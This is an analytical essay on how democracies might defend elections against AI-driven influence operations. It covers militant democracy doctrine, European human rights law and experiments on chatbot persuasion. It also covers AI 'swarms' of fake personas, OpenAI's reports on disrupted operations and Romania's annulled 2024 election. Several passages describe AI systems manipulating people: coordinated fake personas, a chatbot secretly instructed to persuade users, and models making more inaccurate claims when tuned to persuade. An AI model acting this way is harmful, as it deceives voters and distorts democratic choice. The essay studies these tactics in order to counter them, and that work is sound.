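# Defending elections against AI-scaled influence without eroding democratic freedoms

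## Militant democracy and automated influence operations

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish it. Its best-known measure is the party ban. Scholars usually trace the idea to two 1937 articles by the constitutional lawyer Karl Loewenstein, and West Germany wrote a version of it into its constitution in 1949. European courts and governments now apply the same reasoning to influence operations, which are organised, usually concealed and increasingly automated efforts to change what a public believes or how it votes. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election on such grounds in December 2024.

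The doctrine of militant democracy developed around parties that had names, members and leaders. An operation run through invented online personas may have none of these, and much of the current legal debate comes from that mismatch.

### Loewenstein and the Weimar example

Loewenstein left Germany after the Nazis took power in 1933 and was teaching at Amherst College in Massachusetts when he wrote *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). He called fascism "the most effective political technique in modern history" rather than an ideology. Fascists stirred up emotion with incessant propaganda, intimidated opponents with uniformed private militias, and stayed inside the law until power was close. He argued that democracies gave them the means to do this by granting every party free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament (he blamed proportional representation in particular),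 and that democracies' own principle of legality stopped them from making exceptions.

The rest of Loewenstein's argument depends on his claim that fascism is a technique rather than an idea. He took seriously the objection that no state can suppress an idea. Germany had outlawed socialism from 1878 to 1890 and the Social Democrats came back; the tsars had outlawed communism and lost their empire to it. But he saw no evidence in history that a technique is irresistible once its opponents recognise it and fight it. He argued that democracies could not win a contest of emotions, since constitutional government "can appeal only to reason", but they could pass laws against each fascist device. He was willing to suspend basic rights for a while if necessary, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

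Loewenstein used the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended with Hitler, as a warning. Parliament passed a law to protect the republic after the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, was murdered in 1922, but Bavaria defied it, the courts weakened it, and the version renewed in 1930 was feeble. A ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932. After the elections of September 1930, any constitutional amendment needed votes from the parties it would have targeted. Loewenstein conceded that the collapse had causes too complex for a single explanation, so Weimar is more an illustration of his theory than proof of it.

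In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, Loewenstein (1937) sorted Europe's new defensive laws into fourteen groups, ranging from bans on subversive parties and private armies to laws against false rumours and a special political police. The record he assembled is more mixed than his conclusions. Czechoslovakia had the most thorough legislation, yet a successor to its banned German National Socialist party won more votes than any other party in 1935. Estonia's president used emergency powers to stop a fascist coup and then governed through a single party, which Loewenstein counted as a democracy saved "by undemocratic methods". In Austria, Chancellor Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of every kind in May 1933, and nine months later he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution. The main difference between these countries was who held the powers, since the powers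 themselves were much the same.

Loewenstein ended by recommending a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy, at least for a transitional period. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that Loewenstein's model shaped European ideas on how to defend a state against "internal enemies", and that it contains a form of conservatism that can itself damage democracy.

### The German version

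In most of the countries that Loewenstein surveyed, the government decided which groups were subversive, sometimes subject to appeal. West Germany's founders gave the gravest decisions to a court. Article 21(2) of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), which is still the country's constitution, makes a party unconstitutional if, "by reason of their aims or the behaviour of their adherents", it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order or to endanger the state's existence. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may rule that a party is unconstitutional. Article 21(3), added in 2017, provides a milder sanction that cuts such a party off from state funding and tax advantages.

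Under Article 18, individuals who abuse freedom of expression, assembly, association or certain other rights to fight the free democratic basic order forfeit those rights, to an extent that the Constitutional Court sets. Article 9(2) prohibits associations whose aims or activities break the criminal law, or which oppose the constitutional order or international understanding. It does not reserve the decision to the Constitutional Court, and in practice interior ministers issue these bans and administrative courts review them.

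All of these provisions require a defendant, whether a party, an association or a named person. Article 21(1) bears more directly on covert influence because it requires parties to account publicly for the sources and use of their money. Loewenstein had complained that such accounting was unknown in continental Europe.

### The tolerant alternative

Other democracies follow a tolerant tradition, in which the state punishes acts such as violence, fraud and bribery but leaves voters to judge doctrines, however hostile. The United States has gone furthest. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), government may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

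The case for tolerating democracy's enemies rests largely on distrust of whoever would ban them, because the people who identify those enemies also compete with them for votes. Loewenstein called this outlook "democratic fundamentalism", but his own survey gives it some support. He reported that ordinary criminal codes were adequate against rebellion and other overt acts, and that loyal police and armies had put down repeated coup attempts. He also described a 1936 Swiss bill that singled out the Communists by name, drafted by a federal cabinet he suspected of fascist sympathies. He answered that fascists had learned to commit no overt act until the state was too weak to respond, so a government that waited for one would act too late.

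Influence operations can involve impersonation and hidden foreign funding, which a tolerant democracy can punish as conduct without judging anyone's opinions. The militant and tolerant traditions therefore disagree less about these operations than they did about fascist parties. They still disagree about the remedy, particularly whether the state may remove a candidate from the ballot or annul an election result because of deceit by an unknown third party.

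### What the European Convention protects

The European Convention on Human Rights, as applied by the European Court of Human Rights, sets the outer limits for the 46 member states of the Council of Europe.

Article 10 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", so foreign comment on an election is not unlawful merely because it is foreign. Article 11 protects assembly and association, including the right to form and run a political party. Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 obliges states to hold free elections under conditions that let people express their opinion freely. It applies to legislative elections and generally not to presidential ones.

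Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights is a militant democracy provision. It prevents anyone from relying on a Convention right to engage in activity aimed at destroying the Convention rights of others. When the Strasbourg Court applies the article directly, the speech or organisation loses all protection without any balancing, so the Court reserves it for extreme cases. The article also binds governments.

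In all other cases, the Court weighs the competing interests through a proportionality test. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and go no further than necessary to achieve that aim. The Court allows each state some discretion, called the "margin of appreciation", in meeting this test because it considers that national authorities know local conditions better than international judges do.

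*Bowman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) shows how the test works. British law barred anyone outside a candidate's campaign from spending more than £5 on publications promoting a candidate in the period before an election. Prosecutors charged an anti-abortion campaigner, Phyllis Bowman, over leaflets that set out candidates' views. The Court accepted that the limit had a basis in statute and the proper aim of keeping candidates on an equal footing, and that states have a margin of appreciation when they weigh free speech against fair elections. A higher limit might well have survived, but the Court found that this one violated Article 10 because £5 amounted in practice to a complete bar on her leaflets, while newspapers remained free to support or attack any candidate.

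### Influence operations and what they resemble

Suppose a claim spreads that a candidate plans to close the local hospital. A rival who makes the claim under her own name is campaigning. If her party pays a platform to show it to voters and is named as the payer, that is advertising. A nurse who repeats the claim because she wrongly believes it is spreading misinformation. Finabel (2025), a body for cooperation among European armies, uses that word for falsehoods shared in good faith and "disinformation" for deliberate ones. The claim becomes part of an influence operation when someone organises its spread and, usually, hides their role.

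One common method is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. For example, one office might run forty accounts that pose as patients and post about a hospital. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic form as using repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to inflate engagement until a platform's ranking system promotes the message. Investigators detect it because the accounts behave too much alike.

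An AI swarm is harder to spot. The same paper defines it as a group of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. In a swarm, each of the forty patients would have a history and a manner of speaking, and would answer the neighbour who doubted the story.

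In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of AI influence campaign, distinguished by autonomy rather than volume. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct sets of synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers treat as speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves. They report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. A court that hears such a case in the near future will therefore probably be dealing with people who used powerful tools, so someone could in principle be held responsible.

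Foreign interference is covert or unlawful action by another state to affect an election. A foreign minister who openly endorses a candidate has not interfered in this sense. EU documents use the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", put forward in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), a paper from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Schroeder and colleagues treat it as a subset of influence operations, because domestic parties and governments also run such operations. They also note that the EU concept depends more on manipulative behaviour than on whether each message is true. A law against false statements will not cover an influence operation that uses forty invented patients to spread the true claim that a candidate plans to close a hospital.

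### Where the old assumptions fail

Classic militant democracy assumes that the state can identify its opponent, that the opponent's aims are on public record, and that a court has time to hear the case. None of these assumptions holds for an automated, concealed influence operation.

Loewenstein thought secrecy belonged to an earlier age, when revolutionaries hid and states passed laws against secret societies. Fascism, by contrast, needed "the spotlight of the utmost publicity". Covert online campaigns make secrecy a problem again. Investigators may find the accounts but not whoever paid for them, or may trace the money to someone protected by a foreign government. Loewenstein had no good answer to this even in 1937. He thought nothing could be done about propaganda from foreign radio stations, and that a state could not cut off secret money that passed through private hands. Verfassungsblog's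 *A Troubling Triumph in Romania* (2024) argues similarly that the traditional tools were meant for domestic extremists, while the Romanian judges who annulled the election faced a campaign that looked domestic but had its roots abroad.

The candidate who gained from the operation is then often the only person the authorities can act against. But benefiting from an operation is weak evidence of involvement in it. Candidates may not know who is helping them, and a hostile state that wanted someone off the ballot could run a clumsy bot campaign in that person's favour and wait for the authorities to discover it. Much therefore depends on attribution, which means showing who carried out an operation and whether a candidate or party is legally responsible for it.

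Influence operations also may not have a programme that a court could assess. Judges in a German party case can read manifestos and speeches and look at how members behave, but the posts in an influence operation may be moderate, or true, or contradict one another from one community to the next. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to seed the same story among unrelated groups so that it passes for independent agreement. The deception would then lie in the number of apparent speakers, and no single post need be objectionable. The researchers propose that detectors look for abnormal coordination rather than falsehood, which avoids the need for an official censor. But real movements also surge without warning. The researchers concede that telling the two apart is hard and that attackers will learn to imitate real movements. Each false positive would silence citizens who had only agreed with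 each other at the same time.

Proceedings to ban a party can take years, while an influence operation may peak in the last days before a vote. Romania's judges annulled the first round within two weeks of polling day. A court with so little time must either rely on intelligence reports that nobody has tested in a hearing or let a doubtful result stand.

Loewenstein also assumed that fascist methods would stay the same. He wrote that fascist technique had become "conventional and standardized", so legislators could copy one another's statutes and ban each technique. A ban on uniforms works partly because it still applies when the uniform is redesigned. Swarms adapt by definition, so a rule against identical posts or synchronised timing mostly shows their operators what to change.

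Some of Loewenstein's theory applies to automated influence operations. He defended his laws on the ground that they targeted a technique rather than ideas, and lying about who is speaking, or how many people are, is a technique in that sense. But the measures for dissolving organisations fit these operations poorly.

### Marcia's "digital militant democracy"

*Digital Militant Democracy* (Marcia, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe the growing effort by democratic states to defend electoral self-government against AI-enhanced manipulation, disinformation and hybrid interference. Marcia, a legal researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, uses the Romanian ruling as her main example. It treated an opaque digital campaign as a breach of the constitutional right to free elections. She calls the move to bring the digital environment under constitutional law "both necessary and dangerous".

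The danger comes from unsettled questions. Strasbourg case law links free elections to sufficiently informed voters, but Marcia finds that it does not establish which kinds of online manipulation infringe the right to free elections or when a state must intervene. It is unclear who should decide when ordinary campaigning has become interference. The threshold might depend on the number of voters reached, the volume of manipulated material or the timing, and interference months before the official campaign may shape opinion as much as interference during it. It is also unclear whether rules for public platforms should extend to encrypted messaging and informal networks of supporters. Marcia considers the most important question to be what consequences should follow and which institution should impose them.

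She argues that parliaments should legislate in advance, adding unlawful digital interference to the existing procedures for correcting campaign falsehoods and contesting elections, and specifying who may complain, on what grounds and to which body. She also recommends that courts work with cybersecurity agencies, so that a ruling rests on more than a "general impression". Constitutional courts that are left to improvise gain flexibility, she argues, but their tools may later be used to silence an opposition. Parties could also exploit such courts, for instance by circulating a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered recording) of their own candidate to force a ruling.

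She proposes no figure for the threshold, and it is hard to see what figure would work. Reach measures how many people saw something, not how many changed their vote, and operators could stay just under a published limit. Her worry about improvised power still seems well founded, because Austria's ban on subversion in 1933 also looked impartial.

### The instruments and what they put at risk

The measures states have used so far affect quite different groups. Annulling elections, banning parties and excluding candidates affect candidates, parties and their voters, whether or not they took part in the operation. Content laws and platform duties apply to the material and the companies that carry it. An operator abroad may escape all of these measures.

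| Instrument | What it does | Freedom most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | A court or election authority voids a vote and orders a new one | Free elections: voters lose a choice they have already made |
| Party ban | A court dissolves a party or prohibits its activity | Association, and the choice open to voters at later elections |
| Exclusion | An authority or court keeps a candidate or party off one ballot | The right to stand, and voters' choice at that election |
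| Content law | A statute penalises false or synthetic campaign material, or lets a judge order its removal | Expression, including satire and honest mistakes |
| Platform duty | A regulator makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks to elections | Expression, since a cautious company may take down lawful posts |

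## How far AI can sway voters: the experiments and the field evidence

All of these instruments restrict someone's freedom to prevent a harm, so a court applying the proportionality test needs some idea of how large the harm is. Researchers have measured one part of it well, namely how people's opinions change during a ten-minute chat with a language model instructed to persuade them. They know much less about what happens when people aren't paid to have that chat.

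### Persuasion in paid conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised average agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Among some participants surveyed again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

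The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to use evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many commentators had feared most, never added more than one point. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more. One method raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for influence operations because anyone can run a small open model without a company's safeguards.

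Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate overall. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting tuned for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

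The errors seem to result from making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in a statement carried by AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Voters' views of well-known candidates moved less. Lin and colleagues tested real contests in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising is realistically estimated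 to shift vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots moved voters towards their less preferred candidate in all three countries. Chatbots shifted opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points, presumably because few voters had firm views on it. Across countries and models, chatbots that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that promoted left-leaning ones.

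### Newer models and human competitors

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two surveys of 19,145 people. A chatbot conversation raised the share of participants who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points over the control group, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but the researchers adapted the advertising figure for that comparison from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked the video. The chatbots also had more room to argue, since a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the model, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

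The finding that emphasizing facts makes models more persuasive did not replicate consistently. The same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models considerably less so. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Researchers agree that these models can persuade people but disagree about why.

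In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against increasingly skilled people in text chats on British policy issues. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
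|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A covert persona on social media has to keep to roughly those limits, because people would suspect an account that posts 300 flawless words within a second. It would still argue about as well as a championship debater, and an operator could run many such personas.

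### An eight-week field experiment

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI assistant could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the chatbot without those instructions, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

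Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely participants' opinions varied. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as an imaginary ballot proposal, the hidden campaign changed 1 percent of votes and the open conversation changed 21 percent. The margin of error for the hidden campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percent, so its true effect on votes may be zero.

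Part of the explanation is that participants rarely encountered the message. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted participants had come across the topic of basic income, although the researchers had chosen it because it fits conversations about jobs and money. They added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, but 40 percent still never encountered it. Those who did usually saw a remark or two. Sentences mentioning basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

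Better delivery might not have increased the hidden campaign's effect much. The estimated effect on people who received the argument was 0.068, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but changed their minds no more than other participants. Timing may account for some of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes and the hidden campaign's over a longer period.

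Participants targeted by the hidden campaign were also more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, which is a drawback for anyone who might run such a campaign.

These results concern a company that secretly adjusts its own assistant. They are less informative about networks of fake personas, which can bring up politics without arousing suspicion because political argument is common where they post. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions, but they expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

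### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

An operation can change a vote only if the voter sees the message, attends to it, remains persuaded after hearing the other side, and turns out. Participants in the survey experiments are sure to see the message and are paid to attend to it, but the experiments mostly don't test the last two steps.

Even people who use chatbots rarely talk to them about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The people who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

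Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) describe attention as a "critical bottleneck". Long, dense conversations persuade best, but people may not choose to have them. Participants in the study could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that some people enjoy such arguments once they have started, although these participants had signed up for a paid study. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nobody can say with confidence whether hiding that aim would make people more receptive or only less attentive.

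The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots each moved voters, so if both parties used them, the effects should partly cancel out. But rivals cannot easily answer an operation they have not noticed. Timing also matters. Roughly two-thirds of the effect fades within a month, so messages in the final days should count for more than messages in the spring. An operation that stays hidden until just before polling day would therefore be harder to answer and lose less of its effect before the vote.

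Turnout is the least studied step. An average shift of 3 points out of 100 could mean that a few people changed sides, or that many committed voters became slightly less enthusiastic but still voted as they always had. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising supporters. But AI can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

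### What a swarm would change

During the 2016 US presidential election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake American accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues begin their case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* with this operation. They do not call it a complete failure, since it also aimed to spread distrust, but they think it shows the limits of relying on human staff, who cost money, work shifts and can try only so many approaches.

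Swarms might remove those limits. One operator could direct thousands of personas. The software could identify receptive communities, try many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. It could stay in a community for months, so that members got to know the personas before any persona mentioned an election. Much of this addresses exposure, the step where the hidden chatbot did badly.

Some components already exist. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will train their models on the text. In their later paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility among readers.

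The remaining claims are forecasts. In the swarm paper, the routes to democratic harm are conditional and depend on how platforms rank content and earn money. According to the later paper, small models on ordinary computers can cut the time and cost of writing political posts for invented personas, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated real campaign. Adding personas may be cheap, but people still have limited time to read their posts. The evidence for falling costs is much better than the evidence for greater influence.

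### Operations that companies have caught

Much of the public detail on real AI-assisted operations comes from the companies whose products the operators used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases of misuse, including covert influence attempts potentially linked to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's 2026 reports also estimate impact on a six-level scale that rises as an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

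OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in Argentina that defended an alleged cult leader. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts drew fewer than ten reactions. Another operation, probably based in Russia, also had little success on social media but placed articles on African news sites under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. OpenAI put both at the low end of level four because established news outlets had published some of the material.

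A third case was close to a natural experiment. An operator linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven posts from one request, and six different accounts on X published one each. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers received 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

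Later cases fit the same pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement, and OpenAI placed the activity at level one. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that promoted a supposed research institute whose website consisted largely of other people's work. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000.

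The largest effort in these reports is Chinese. In February 2026 OpenAI described a programme that used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to harass dissidents and critics in China and abroad. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

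That case also shows the limits of this evidence, because the programme relied partly on models that its staff ran themselves and OpenAI could not observe. Companies find operations that both use their services and make mistakes, so the published cases may be clumsier than average. A company also has an interest in reporting that it stopped an operation early. The reports support only the modest conclusion that access to AI did not by itself give these operators an audience.

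### Small effects and other harms

For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about AI's effect on votes. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the scenario in which AI persuasion skews election results "isn't even close". Velez and colleagues say their result fits a long line of research in which persuasion worked better in experiments than outside them. They do not dismiss the risk, since a small effect could matter in a close election and people are using chatbots in more of their daily lives.

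Simon is more concerned about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. Schroeder and colleagues similarly argue that a swarm of AI personas could do harm without changing anyone's vote. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others appear to think. A crowd's combined judgment can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently, which a swarm's personas do not. The effect could spread well beyond the people who saw the posts. In their Africa paper, they warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who use social media to gauge public feeling could report a manufactured majority as a real one.

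They also warn that automated abuse could drive candidates and journalists out of public life, and that persistent doubts about electoral commissions and courts could make voters more willing to accept a postponed election or a rejected result.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence on persuasion. Trust in institutions was falling before generative AI existed, and the contribution of fake accounts is hard to isolate. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of widespread manipulation spreads as much confusion as a successful deception would. If so, officials who exaggerate an operation's reach may be helping it. Damage to trust is a good reason to act against fake accounts at any time of year, but a weaker reason to cancel a particular vote, since cancelling it also damages trust.

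### What the evidence can say about one election

Experiments can measure persuasion by using a control group, but nobody can observe how a country would have voted without an influence operation. Researchers can estimate how much an operation could have changed the vote, which is sometimes enough to rule out that it decided the result.

Suppose platform records showed that 50,000 voters had long exchanges with fake personas before a referendum. If each exchange worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, about 10,500 people would have changed their votes. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the exchanges could have overturned a lead of just under 21,000. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that no effect fades, that nobody hears a reply, and that voters hold their views on the referendum as loosely as Americans hold theirs on basic income. If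 the winning side led by 300,000 votes, the exchanges almost certainly did not decide the result.

If it led by 5,000 votes, the same calculation would prove very little, because the number of changed votes might be close to zero or more than enough to overturn the lead. The experiments cannot narrow that range for a particular electorate in a particular week. First rounds with many candidates are especially hard to judge, because only a small gap may separate the third-placed candidate from the second, who goes through to the run-off.

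Investigators seldom have data as good as those in the example. A campaign such as the one on TikTok before Romania's annulled vote leaves view counts, which can include repeat viewings, automated accounts and people who cannot vote. Even an accurate count of viewers would not show who watched to the end or who already supported the candidate. Investigators may be able to prove that an operation took place, how large it was and sometimes who paid for it, but if the law also requires proof that it changed the result, they will rarely have it.

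## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in which more than nine million people had already voted. The court did not find that an influence operation had changed the result. Its evidence was a set of intelligence notes that the president had declassified on 4 December. Prosecutors have since traced part of the money behind the first-round winner's TikTok campaign, but they have shown much less about who directed the campaign, or whether any one person did.

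### The exclusion of Diana Șoșoacă

The Constitutional Court had already stretched its powers that autumn when, on 5 October 2024, it excluded Diana Șoșoacă, a far-right member of the European Parliament, from the presidential ballot because of her behaviour and public statements. The judges considered these hostile to Romania's membership of NATO and the EU and to the constitution's liberal democratic principles. Bianca Selejan-Gutan explains in *The Second Round that Wasn't* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Romanian law lets the judges remove a candidate only on legal grounds, such as failure to meet formal requirements. One judge dissented, objecting that the majority had invented two conditions "of an obviously subjective nature".

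The Romanian judges created their own test for barring a candidate shortly before the campaign and applied it to Șoșoacă, whereas West Germany's founders had written down in advance what a party must have done to lose its rights and which court would decide. Șoșoacă's case involved no fake accounts or hidden money, but Selejan-Gutan thinks the same "innovative" style of interpretation made the December annulment possible. Election officials later relied on the Șoșoacă ruling to exclude Călin Georgescu.

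### From the first round to the annulment

Georgescu ran as an independent. He opposed NATO and the EU and had praised Vladimir Putin, the wartime dictator Ion Antonescu, and the Iron Guard, Romania's fascist movement of the 1930s. Polls gave him about 5 percent a few weeks before the vote, and he took part in no televised debates. On 24 November he came first with 22.94 percent. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, also reached the run-off, finishing 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Romanians searched for Georgescu's name on Google nearly two million times that night, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024).

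Some of the apparent surge may have been polling error. Even exit polls, which questioned people who had just voted, put Ciolacu first and understated Georgescu's support. They also left out Romanians abroad, who heavily favoured Georgescu.

In the first legal challenge, Cristian Terheș, a defeated candidate, alleged fraud in the votes for Lasconi, not Georgescu, and the Constitutional Court ordered a recount on 28 November, as Romania Insider's *Romania's Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes* (2024) describes. The Supreme Council of National Defence, which the president chairs, met the same day and announced that state and non-state actors had launched cyberattacks to influence the election. It added that TikTok had given one candidate, unnamed but widely understood to be Georgescu, massive exposure without labelling his videos as a candidate's, which electoral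 rules required.

On 2 December, after a partial recount, the judges found no fraud and validated the first round. They had not asked to see the council's classified material. President Klaus Iohannis declassified it on 4 December, and the judges immediately received new complaints. On 5 December they announced that the deadline for challenging the first round had passed, so they would not examine the complaints until after the run-off on 8 December. On 6 December they annulled the election. Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, and election officials had to stop them.

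### How the judges justified the annulment

On 2 December, Romania's Constitutional Court applied Article 52 of the election statute, which allows annulment if fraud has affected who wins or which candidates reach the run-off. On 6 December it relied directly on a broader rule, Article 146(f) of the constitution, and on its general role as guardian of the constitution. Article 146(f) requires the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure and to confirm the results. The court could therefore annul the election without anyone filing a complaint in time or showing that the breaches had changed the order of the candidates.

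It also meant that the judges acted on their own initiative, with no opposing parties. Georgescu later complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations and nowhere to appeal. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his application without deciding whether the annulment was justified, but its decision, *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), contains a careful summary of the Romanian ruling.

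The judges reasoned that voters can choose freely only if they can form an opinion freely. From this they derived a right to accurate information about the candidates from every source, including online ones, and a right to protection from unlawful and disproportionate influence. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) calls the first the right to be "correctly informed". The judges thought the state had a duty to prevent such influence as well as refrain from it. They cited a declaration on digital technologies from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers. The Commission adopted the declaration at a session that opened on the day of the ruling.

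The judges applied the right to be correctly informed to a specific breach of election law. Georgescu's promotional videos lacked the labels required on campaign material, so viewers could not tell that they were watching political advertising. Applied more broadly, the right could justify annulling almost any election, because every campaign misleads somebody. An official can establish that a label is missing without judging whether the video is true. But a missing label normally leads to a fine or a removal order, and the judges did not say how many unlabelled videos would justify annulling an election.

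The court also held that Georgescu's opponents had not competed on equal terms. It found that one candidate had used digital technologies and AI in a hidden and manipulative way and had received preferential treatment on social media. A candidate commits the first wrong, but a platform commits the second, perhaps without the candidate's knowledge. The court did not clearly separate the two or settle how much Georgescu himself had organised.

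The judges' most concrete finding concerned money. Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending to the Permanent Electoral Authority, but the intelligence notes described a costly promotional effort. The judges also said it was common knowledge that campaigns cost money. They concluded that he had breached the principle of transparency, which raised suspicions about the fairness of the election.

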